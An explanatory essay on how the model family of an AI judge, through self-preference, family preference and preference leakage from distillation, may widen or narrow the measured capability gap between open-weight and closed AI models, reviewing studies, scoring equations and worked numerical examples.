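# Whether an AI judge's model family distorts the measured gap between open and closed models

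## How AI judges score models, and what the open-closed gap is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. The open-closed gap is the difference in measured capability between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Analysts state it in points on a test or in months since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

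Another language model, the judge, assigns many of the scores in such comparisons. The judge often grades models from the company that made it alongside others, so part of a reported gap could reflect the choice of judge.

### Why language models grade other language models

Before chatbots, researchers had two main ways to grade free text, both described in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Expert panels are thorough but expensive and not always consistent. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text and miss most of the meaning. Multiple-choice tests avoided the need to grade free text by asking only questions with one right answer.

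Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that users strongly preferred chatbots tuned on human feedback to the raw models underneath, yet standard test scores barely differed between the two. Human ratings captured the difference but were slow and costly. The team therefore used GPT-4 instead of people to rate answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, and found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They also ran Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers.

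Since these early days, AI judges have sometimes scored answers from their own model family. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a popular benchmark of 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, in which GPT-4 compared every model's answer with a baseline answer written by a different version of GPT-4. In medicine, OpenAI's models are the most common judges, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026).

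### Three formats, one question

Suppose a user asks, "My basil keeps going black in the fridge. How should I store it?" Answer A says in two sentences to trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water on the counter. Answer B is a page long. It gives the same advice about stems and water, adds tips on freezing, and then recommends putting the glass in the fridge.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question with both answers and returns "A", "B" or "tie". For a direct score, it receives one answer at a time and returns a number, perhaps 8 out of 10 for A and 6 for B. A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of yes/no criteria:

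- Tells the user to keep the basil out of the fridge. (A: yes. B: no.)
- Tells the user to stand the stems in water. (A: yes. B: yes.)
- Contains advice that would damage the basil. (A: no. B: yes.)

A "yes" on the last criterion subtracts points. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, works this way, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a weight that the judge does not see (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

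Pairwise comparison takes much more work as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Careful researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders, and many count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Direct scoring needs no pairs, but the scores tend to shift when the judge changes. Rubrics avoid the problems of both formats, but someone has to write the criteria, and the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets them.

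The basil question has no single correct answer, so it calls for open-ended grading, in which the judge decides how good each answer is. In reference-answer grading, the judge only checks whether an answer matches a known correct one, which leaves less room for taste and error. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, each run in two orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials when it graded unaided, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

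### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half. A win rate depends on the opposition, however, and 60% against weak models may mean less than 45% against strong ones. Leaderboards often use the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

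P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts at once.

This formula has no term for the judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby et al., 2026) adds one for the judge's affinity to each candidate. If two models are equally strong but the judge has an affinity of 0.4 for one of them, that model will win about 60% of the time, and the plain formula will give it a lead of 0.4 in strength. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge narrows the error bars but does not correct this error.

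### Judge lineage

Judge lineage means how a judge is related to a model it grades. The relation is closest when a model grades its own answers. Self-preference is the tendency to rate those answers higher than their quality warrants, and it seems to be common. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A judge can also grade another model in its family, such as a different size of Qwen, and a judge that overrates models in its family shows family preference.

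Models can also be related through training data, which is harder to spot. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation, and the student can pick up its teacher's style, formatting and wording. A judge related to the teacher may then score the student higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. In their experiments, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from a French company, on answers by GPT-4o and then had GPT-4o judge the result. The two models have different makers, so checking who made them would not reveal the connection.

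Outsiders can rarely check for this kind of descent, because most developers do not disclose their training data. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through distillation or similar data, and say that how to measure relatedness is an open question. So an "unrelated" judge is one with no known relation to the candidate.

### What cancels and what does not

A simple piece of bookkeeping separates the ways in which a judge can affect a score. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, write the average score that judge *j* gives candidate *c* as a sum of four parts:

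score(*j*, *c*) = average + severity(*j*) + quality(*c*) + interaction(*j*, *c*)

Severity is how far the judge marks everybody up or down. The interaction is whatever this judge adds for this candidate in particular, and favouritism belongs there. Now subtract the open model's score from the closed model's score under the same judge. The average and the severity appear in both, so they drop out:

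gap under *j* = difference in quality + difference in interaction

Some invented numbers show what this does. The closed model deserves 75 and the open model 70, so the true gap is 5.

| Judge | Closed model | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Harsh: 10 points off everything | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Harsh, with a lift of 4 for its closed relative | 69 | 60 | 9 |
| As above, plus a lift of 3 for an open model trained on the judge's outputs | 69 | 63 | 6 |
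| Harsh, with the lift of 3 only (the closed model comes from a rival company) | 65 | 63 | 2 |

The harsh judge doesn't distort the gap. Raising the closed relative's score nearly doubles the gap, and also raising the open descendant's score reverses most of that increase. In the last row, the same kind of bias hides more than half of the open model's shortfall. The direction of the error therefore depends on which model has the closer tie to the judge. The error also affects gaps measured in months. If closed models gain one point a month and the judge adds 4 points to every generation of its closed family, an open model that trails by five months will seem to trail by nine.

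In practice, differences in judges' severity cancel out when models are compared. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, had three judges score about 450 transcripts. GPT-5.2 was by far the strictest, with a mean score of 3.43, compared with 4.06 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.15 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude models still led the others by similar margins under all three judges, with leads of 0.39 points under GPT-5.2, 0.34 under Claude and 0.35 under Gemini.

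To find favouritism, a researcher can compare the scores that different judges give the same answers. This removes differences in answer quality but not in the judges' severity, so raw scores alone can mislead. Ansari and colleagues asked eight models to grade one another's answers to doctors' questions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher out of eight. A judge that marks everything down can produce both results, because ranks remove the effect of severity.

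A judge swap re-grades the same stored answers with a different judge and uses both subtractions. Subtracting the gap under one judge from the gap under another cancels both quality and severity. In the table, the favouring judge's gap of 9 minus the neutral judge's gap of 5 leaves only the lift of 4. A swap can't reveal a bias that both judges share, because the subtraction cancels that too.

Panels of judges have the same problem. Here, a candidate's "quality" is its average score across the panel, so averaging the neutral judge's gap of 5 with the favouring judge's 9 gives 7, when the true gap is 5. Finding the true gap requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings, predicting each judge's score from the human score for the same answer, the judge's general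 leniency, and separate bonuses for the judge's own answers and for those of its family.

Their equation also includes a slope for each judge, because some judges spread their marks more widely than others. A judge with a steep slope widens every gap without favouring any model. This may matter in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), where two judges graded descriptions written by AI agents. The Gemini judge scored the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents 0.07 to 0.10 higher than the GPT-5.4 judge did, but scored the Qwen agent 0.01 lower. The three closed models' average lead over Qwen was therefore 0.28 under the GPT-5.4 judge and 0.37 under the Gemini judge. Own-family favouritism can't explain the difference, since the Gemini agent gained the least of the three. The Gemini judge may favour something that closed models share, or it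 may just use more of the scale, but four agents are too few to tell which.

### "Closed" is not a family

All this concerns a judge and one candidate, but claims about the gap concern two classes of model. Closed models come from competing companies, so a GPT judge that favours GPT models has no obvious reason to favour Claude or Gemini.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five closed judges re-grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and compared the results with the human votes, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The closed judges did not consistently favor closed models. Google's judge scored Google's systems 0.155 higher than the voters did and OpenAI's 0.125 higher, but Anthropic's 0.110 lower. OpenAI's judge scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did and OpenAI's own slightly lower. OpenAI's judge ran with its reasoning switched off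 and agreed poorly with the voters overall, so it may not be typical.

In the same data, all five judges scored the systems from Alibaba and Mistral lower than the voters did. Openness is a poor explanation for this, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was the only open-weight system of the nine and Mistral's entry was closed. The votes also don't show whether the judges or the voters were right.

Some model families also include both open and closed models. OpenAI makes the open-weight GPT-oss-120B as well as the closed GPT-5, and Google makes the open-weight Gemma models as well as the closed Gemini models. A GPT judge can therefore favor or penalize models on either side of the open-closed gap. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared single judges with a majority vote of five. After adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency, they found that it overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and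 underrated GPT-oss-120B by 1.5.

A closed judge's family preference directly raises only one company's scores, so its effect on the open-closed gap depends on how the analyst computes the gap. If the closed score is an average over three companies, 4 extra points for one of them widen the gap by only 1.3 points. If the analyst compares the best closed model with the best open one, the effect depends on where the model from the judge's family ranks. Suppose a rival's closed model leads with 75 and the best open model has 70. If the model from the judge's family would otherwise score 73, the extra 4 points raise it to 77 and widen the gap from 5 to 7. If it would otherwise score 70, it rises to 74, still behind the rival, and the gap doesn't change.

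## The case that AI judges exaggerate the lead of closed models

Suppose that most AI judges are closed models, that closed judges overrate models from their own families, and that open judges do not. Closed models would then receive unearned points in study after study while open models received few, and averaging over many studies would not remove the distortion. Part of the reported lead of closed models would come from the choice of judge.

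The researchers behind this argument mostly study judges rather than the gap between open and closed models. Pombal and colleagues warn that judges' bias towards themselves may "misguide practitioners into believing certain systems are better than others". *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a "model monoculture" in which judge and candidate learned from the same data and have the same gaps in their knowledge. On their account, a GPT judge will give high marks to a GPT answer containing an error that GPT models tend to miss. An open model that makes different errors would lose points for them, while the GPT model would keep its points.

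### How common closed judges are

The best counts of which models serve as judges also come from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the 130 that identified their judges, 71 used only closed models, 26 used only open ones, and 33 used both. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, compared with 35 for Google's and 27 for Anthropic's.

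Open judges have become more common, but they haven't replaced closed ones. In the first two months of 2026, 22 of 44 studies (50%) used an open judge, compared with 37 of 86 earlier studies (43%). The share using a closed judge stayed at about 80%.

The review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues covers fewer studies but finds an even heavier reliance on one company's models. GPT models were judges in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used no other model family as a judge. Only two of the 49 tested whether judges favoured their own outputs.

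Closed judges could be even more common in other fields than in medicine, because hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside service and so have a reason to run an open judge on their own machines. Many of the medical studies also don't compare open and closed models. And a count of studies gives a small trial of a note-taking tool the same weight as a widely quoted leaderboard.

### Which judges favour their relatives

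The main evidence that closed judges favour models from their own family, and that open judges don't, comes from a study published in August 2025 by Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services. It covered nine models: three versions of Claude, two of GPT, two of Llama 3 and two from Mistral. Each model answered the same 596 prompts, about a third of which asked for summaries. Trained raters, three per answer, scored the 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers with the same rubric.

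The team then fitted their equation to all the scores at once. The equation includes separate bonuses for a judge's own answers and for those of other models in its family, and it adjusts for which of the six qualities is being rated. In the paper's illustration, a judge with a slope of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.25 for its own answers grades two answers that both have a human score of 0.5. It gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

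In the real data, GPT and Claude judges gave a positive family bonus to other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated their own answers, but the two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

These effects are small, but so are the differences between the models. The judges gave most models an average between 0.90 and 1.00, a tenth of the scale. The team point out that a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about the size of the self-preference they measured. If a closed model should score 0.96 and an open one 0.95, a bonus of 0.02 for the closed model triples its lead. However, the team's own example compares two closed models, so the bonus there would only change which company looks better.

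Noise in the human scores limits how far the family result can be trusted. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but largely because most answers earned high marks. On a measure that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, they reached only 0.28. If the raters missed part of what makes strong answers strong, a judge's recognition of that quality would register as favouritism in the equation, and the strongest models would look the most biased. The self-preference estimates roughly fit that pattern, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet above zero and the small Llama below it.

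It explains the family bonuses less well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of the older and weaker Claude 2. The GPT and Claude family bonuses remained when the team controlled for answer length, removed the weakest models, and replaced the human scores with those of judges from an uninvolved family. So the finding that these closed judges favoured models from their own families looks fairly solid.

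The evidence for a contrast with open judges is much weaker. It covers only four families, and the GPT family bonus comes from two models grading each other. Mistral makes both open and closed models, so its family is not a clear example of an open judge. The team also used 90% confidence intervals for thirteen bonuses (nine own, four family), which would produce about one false positive even if no judge were biased. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. Awuni and colleagues, who tested only open-weight judges, found that all four families, including Llama, favoured their own.

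### The MT-Bench re-analysis

A 2026 study by Katoch and colleagues also appears to support this case. They re-analysed GPT-4's MT-Bench judgements with their extended Bradley-Terry formula, including terms for answer order and length. They estimated the judge's affinity for its own family at 0.411, which would give a GPT model about a 60% chance of beating an equally strong rival.

The number deserves little weight because the paper gives no confidence interval for it, so the true value could be close to zero. The paper reports an interval for the effect of answer order, −0.253 to +0.076, and treats that effect as confirmed even though the interval includes zero. The upper bound may be missing a minus sign, since the estimate of −0.165 is halfway between −0.253 and −0.076.

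If GPT-4 made all the judgements, as the paper's description suggests, a deeper problem is that the verdicts can't show whether GPT models are stronger or the judge favours them. If GPT models win more often than the others, they could be stronger by 0.4 or the judge could favour them by 0.4, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. The software still returns an estimate because the fitting method pulls every value towards zero, which divides the advantage between strength and favouritism. That division depends on the method, not on evidence about the judge. The single-answer scores that the team combined with the pairwise verdicts don't solve this if they also came from GPT-4.

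The corrections also seem to go the wrong way. If a judge favours GPT models, removing that favour should lower their estimated strength. But according to a chart caption in the paper, "provider-affiliated models" receive the largest upward corrections and the others move down. Adjustments for order or length might outweigh the adjustment for affinity, but the paper doesn't explain the conflict. Taken at face value, the upward corrections would mean that GPT-4 had underrated its provider's models.

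### How a judge could favour relatives without recognising them

Judges usually see answers without the names of the models that wrote them, so favouritism needs some other route. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges reward text they find easy to predict. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model:

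perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*(token, given everything before it))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gave each token that came next a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gave each one a probability of 1/10. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity when it evaluates them. Another model from the same family, with similar training, should produce text that is nearly as predictable to it. If judges give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, they will favour their own families even without any information about which model wrote each answer.

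One of the paper's examples shows how this might look. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it is a language model and can't see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, both preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer with the disclaimer. Neither answer contains a mistake, so the verdict depends on stylistic habits.

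To measure the bias, Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a person's verdict on two answers. GPT-4's verdict matched the person's in 94.5% of cases where the person preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where the person preferred a rival's. This 52-percentage-point difference was the largest among the eight judges tested.

The team then sorted pairs of answers by how much more predictable one was than the other. Four of the six judges in this test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Whether one of the answers was the judge's own made little difference for these four, which suggests that predictability mattered more than authorship.

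The team couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so it left those two judges out and tested the explanation only on open models, even though GPT-4 had the strongest bias. Later results suggest that predictability explains part of the effect. Adding it to a statistical model cut the family effect by 61% in Awuni and colleagues' data, but Pombal and colleagues still found some self-preference among the answers that judges found most predictable.

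This mechanism does not depend on whether a model is open or closed. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, both open, also overrated their own answers, and open judges should favour related models for the same reason closed judges do. The mechanism widens the measured gap only if closed judges do most of the grading, or if closed models' text is especially predictable to open judges. GPT-style answers may be predictable to Vicuna, for example, because its developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

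### From one company's models to closed models in general

So far, the evidence concerns GPT judges that favour GPT models and Claude judges that favour Claude models. Closed models as a whole would benefit only if closed judges also favoured other companies' closed models, or if one company's judge produced most of the figures that people quote.

AI judges could favour models from other companies if leading models resemble one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so only agreement above 82% counts. Nine AI judges, given no answer key, then marked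 a range of models' free-text answers to exam questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A GPT judge might therefore favour Claude because both are highly capable. But a strong open model would benefit too, since the similarity depends on capability rather than openness. All nine judges were open-weight, so the study didn't test whether a closed judge behaves this way.

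A more direct hint comes from HealthBench, where Pombal and colleagues adjusted for each judge's general leniency. They found that GPT-5 overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0 points out of 100 and Claude Sonnet overrated GPT-5 by 1.9, while all nine open-weight judges underrated GPT-5. However, GPT-5 overrated the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick by even more, 2.5 points. The study compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges, four of them open-weight, so the results show that open and closed judges disagree about GPT-5 but not which of them are right. The weaker judges may also miss some of what makes the best answers good, which would shrink every gap between models regardless of who made them.

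In Han and Kim's re-grading of Chatbot Arena answers, Google's judge scored OpenAI's systems higher than the voters did but Anthropic's lower, which is evidence against a general preference for closed models.

It is easier to show that one company's judges dominate, at least in medicine, where more than half of the studies in the smaller review used only GPT judges. Even there, the effect on the gap depends on how the analyst computes the gap and where the GPT models rank. Extending the argument beyond medicine would require the same count for the leaderboards and reports behind the usual claims that open models trail by some number of points or months.

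## The case that AI judges hide how far open-weight models trail

Many open-weight models were trained partly on text that closed models wrote. If a judge from the same family as one of those closed models favors the habits an open model picked up from that text, the open model scores higher for resembling the judge, and the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

AI judges are likely to score models trained on their own family's outputs, because developers and evaluators both commonly use the strongest model available. Li and colleagues found models distilled from the GPT series among the candidates in all three benchmarks they examined that used GPT-4 as the judge (AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench).

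### Vicuna and the imitation models of 2023

An early case is Vicuna-13B, an open model released in March 2023 by LMSYS, the university group that later built Chatbot Arena. The team trained LLaMA, a raw language model from Meta, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The training took a day and cost about $300. To grade Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, then showed it Vicuna's answer beside a rival's and asked it to score each out of 10. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its title, and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

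The same Vicuna answers earned 638 points beside ChatGPT's but 704 beside those of Alpaca, a weaker open model from Stanford, so the total depended on which model Vicuna was compared with. The scoring was also generous. LLaMA, which had no chat training, still earned 74% as many points as Vicuna, so Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total is less impressive than it sounds.

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what this kind of training teaches. They trained their own imitation models rather than testing Vicuna. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and learned from up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output from ShareGPT and other public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation answers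 as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The imitation training didn't narrow the gap on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, so the gap grew from 11 points to 16, even though the raters judged the two models nearly equal. LLaMA's scores on exam questions and coding problems didn't improve either.

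The models had learned the form of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, raw LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for raw LLaMA to 98% for the imitation model. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with the same layout as ChatGPT (an overview, a list of differences, a summary) but got the content completely wrong.

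So open-ended grading can hide a large gap. But the study doesn't show that this happened because the judge and teacher came from the same model family, since human raters missed the gap too. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the human ratings but favored ChatGPT slightly more, so the gap was, if anything, wider under GPT-4.

The result is also old, and it depended on a mismatch between the training data and the test. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same LLaMA on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27. Distillation can pass on real skill when the training data cover that skill. A current open model that learned coding or reasoning from a closed one may deserve some of the extra points a judge gives it.

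### Preference leakage, step by step

To isolate the judge's effect, Li and colleagues trained student models that differed only in their teacher. They started with the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, because the chat versions might already have learned from other models. Three teachers (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained one copy of each base model on each teacher's answers. Pairs of students then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and both of their teachers compared the answers.

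Here is the result on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two copies of Mistral-7B, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge picked its own student, so swapping the judge reversed the result. The leakage score takes each student's win rate under its own teacher and asks how far it lies above that student's average under the two judges:

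GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

Leakage score: the mean of the two, 18.4%

When the students are about equally good and the judges declare no ties, the score is close to the change in win rate, in percentage points, from switching judges (18.3 here).

Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral as the student and 27.9% with Qwen. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. That could be because neither judge favours its own student, or because both prefer the same kind of text and so favour each other's students just as much. Either way, replacing the closed GPT-4o with the open Llama would hardly have changed the outcome, while replacing it with Gemini, another closed model, changed it a great deal.

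Those figures all come from the closest of three kinds of relation that the team defined, in which the judge itself wrote the training data. In the second, inheritance, the judge and the model that wrote the data are parent and child: one learned from the other's outputs or began as a copy of it. In the third, they merely belong to the same family. The team measured all three with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

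| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (same series) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (different series) | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for outsiders tracing a model's ancestry, since the judge's habits passed through an extra generation almost unchanged. The last row is reassuring for anyone testing new candidates on old benchmarks, or old candidates on new ones. Leakage also grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers rather than from the teacher's own answers.

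The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers, so their bias didn't seem to depend on recognising them. However, a small classifier trained for the task identified the right teacher out of three 82% of the time. Much of the effect came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Maths questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage.

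### When the student meets its teacher

All of these contests were between two open students, whereas the open-closed gap is measured between an open model and a closed one. If the closed model comes from the judge's own family, it shows the habits the student learned even more strongly, so the judge may raise both models' scores. The argument for a hidden gap is therefore strongest when one company's model is both teacher and judge, and the leading closed model comes from a rival company.

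Li and colleagues looked for leakage on real leaderboards by comparing ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Preview is the judge, with ranks on LMArena (now Arena), where people vote. AlpacaEval ranked GPT-4 Preview 1.00 place higher than LMArena did, and three sizes of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher. The team concluded that leakage can have a bigger effect than a judge's preference for its own answers.

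Three models are too few to support that conclusion. An average of 1.33 means four places in total, and if one Vicuna model had moved one place less, the two figures would be equal. The three are also sizes of the same model with much the same training, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The comparison also has no control group of unrelated models, so it can't show how much ranks move between these leaderboards anyway. Whether human votes are the right yardstick is a separate question. Even if the figures are taken at face value, the judge raised teacher and student by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed.

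A less prominent test in the same paper seems to be evidence against a hidden gap. The team collected human-labelled comparisons between GPT-4 and open student models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, and counted an AI judge's mistakes in each direction. As the formula is written, the judge's rate of wrongly choosing GPT-4 was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the student. The team treats this number as a measure of leakage, but a judge that errs towards GPT-4 makes the student look worse. A fair judge might show some of the same imbalance, because a person's vote for the weaker model is more likely to be a mistake.

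### Resemblance instead of ownership

Leakage experiments need a known teacher. The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues needs only the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right, chance agreement is 81.1%, since two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. If the models actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 8.9 / 18.9, or 0.47. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

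In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 hard exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine AI judges, which then marked the free-text answers right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model being marked averaged 0.84. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

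As the team say, this correlation doesn't establish a cause. The accuracy control is also imperfect, because a model can be better at free text than its multiple-choice score suggests. And because the judges were checking facts, the most likely mechanism is that a judge misses mistakes it would make itself, rather than favoring a familiar style.

If the bias does follow resemblance, though, knowing who owns the judge is little help in predicting which models it will favor. An open model would gain from any judge whose habits and blind spots it shares, whoever made either of them. It could come to resemble a judge through distillation or training on similar data, so a judge from a third company would not be neutral by default. Analysts also tend to report the highest-scoring open model. Among several open models of equal quality, that will be the one most like the judge, so this selection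 can itself shrink the measured gap.

### Documented and alleged descent

How much of this applies today depends on which leading open models learned from closed ones. The developers of the 2023 models disclosed that Vicuna learned from ChatGPT conversations and Alpaca from 52,000 examples generated by an earlier OpenAI model. Li and colleagues note that few such pairs of models are publicly documented. The detailed claims about the leading open-weight developers of 2025 and 2026, most of whom are Chinese, come from their American competitors and the US government.

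In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A much longer account followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gives these counts for five of them:

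| Developer and models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The evidence is Anthropic's own record of traffic to its service, which it says it can link to the labs with high confidence. Such records are good evidence that somebody sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how the answers were used. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

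The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling models from several companies. The advisory says, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, it lists models and skills without the records behind them, and the DeepSeek list can't be right as it stands. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and neither teacher model existed before August of that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the discrepancy, but not the stated dates.

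China's Commerce Ministry replied that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or in law, as Caixin reported in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry's denial doesn't show what any of the developers trained on. Part of the dispute is about permission. Fortune (2026) described a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Permission doesn't affect the measured gap, because a student model will pick up the same habits from a text whether its developer bought it, scraped it from public websites or obtained it by fraud.

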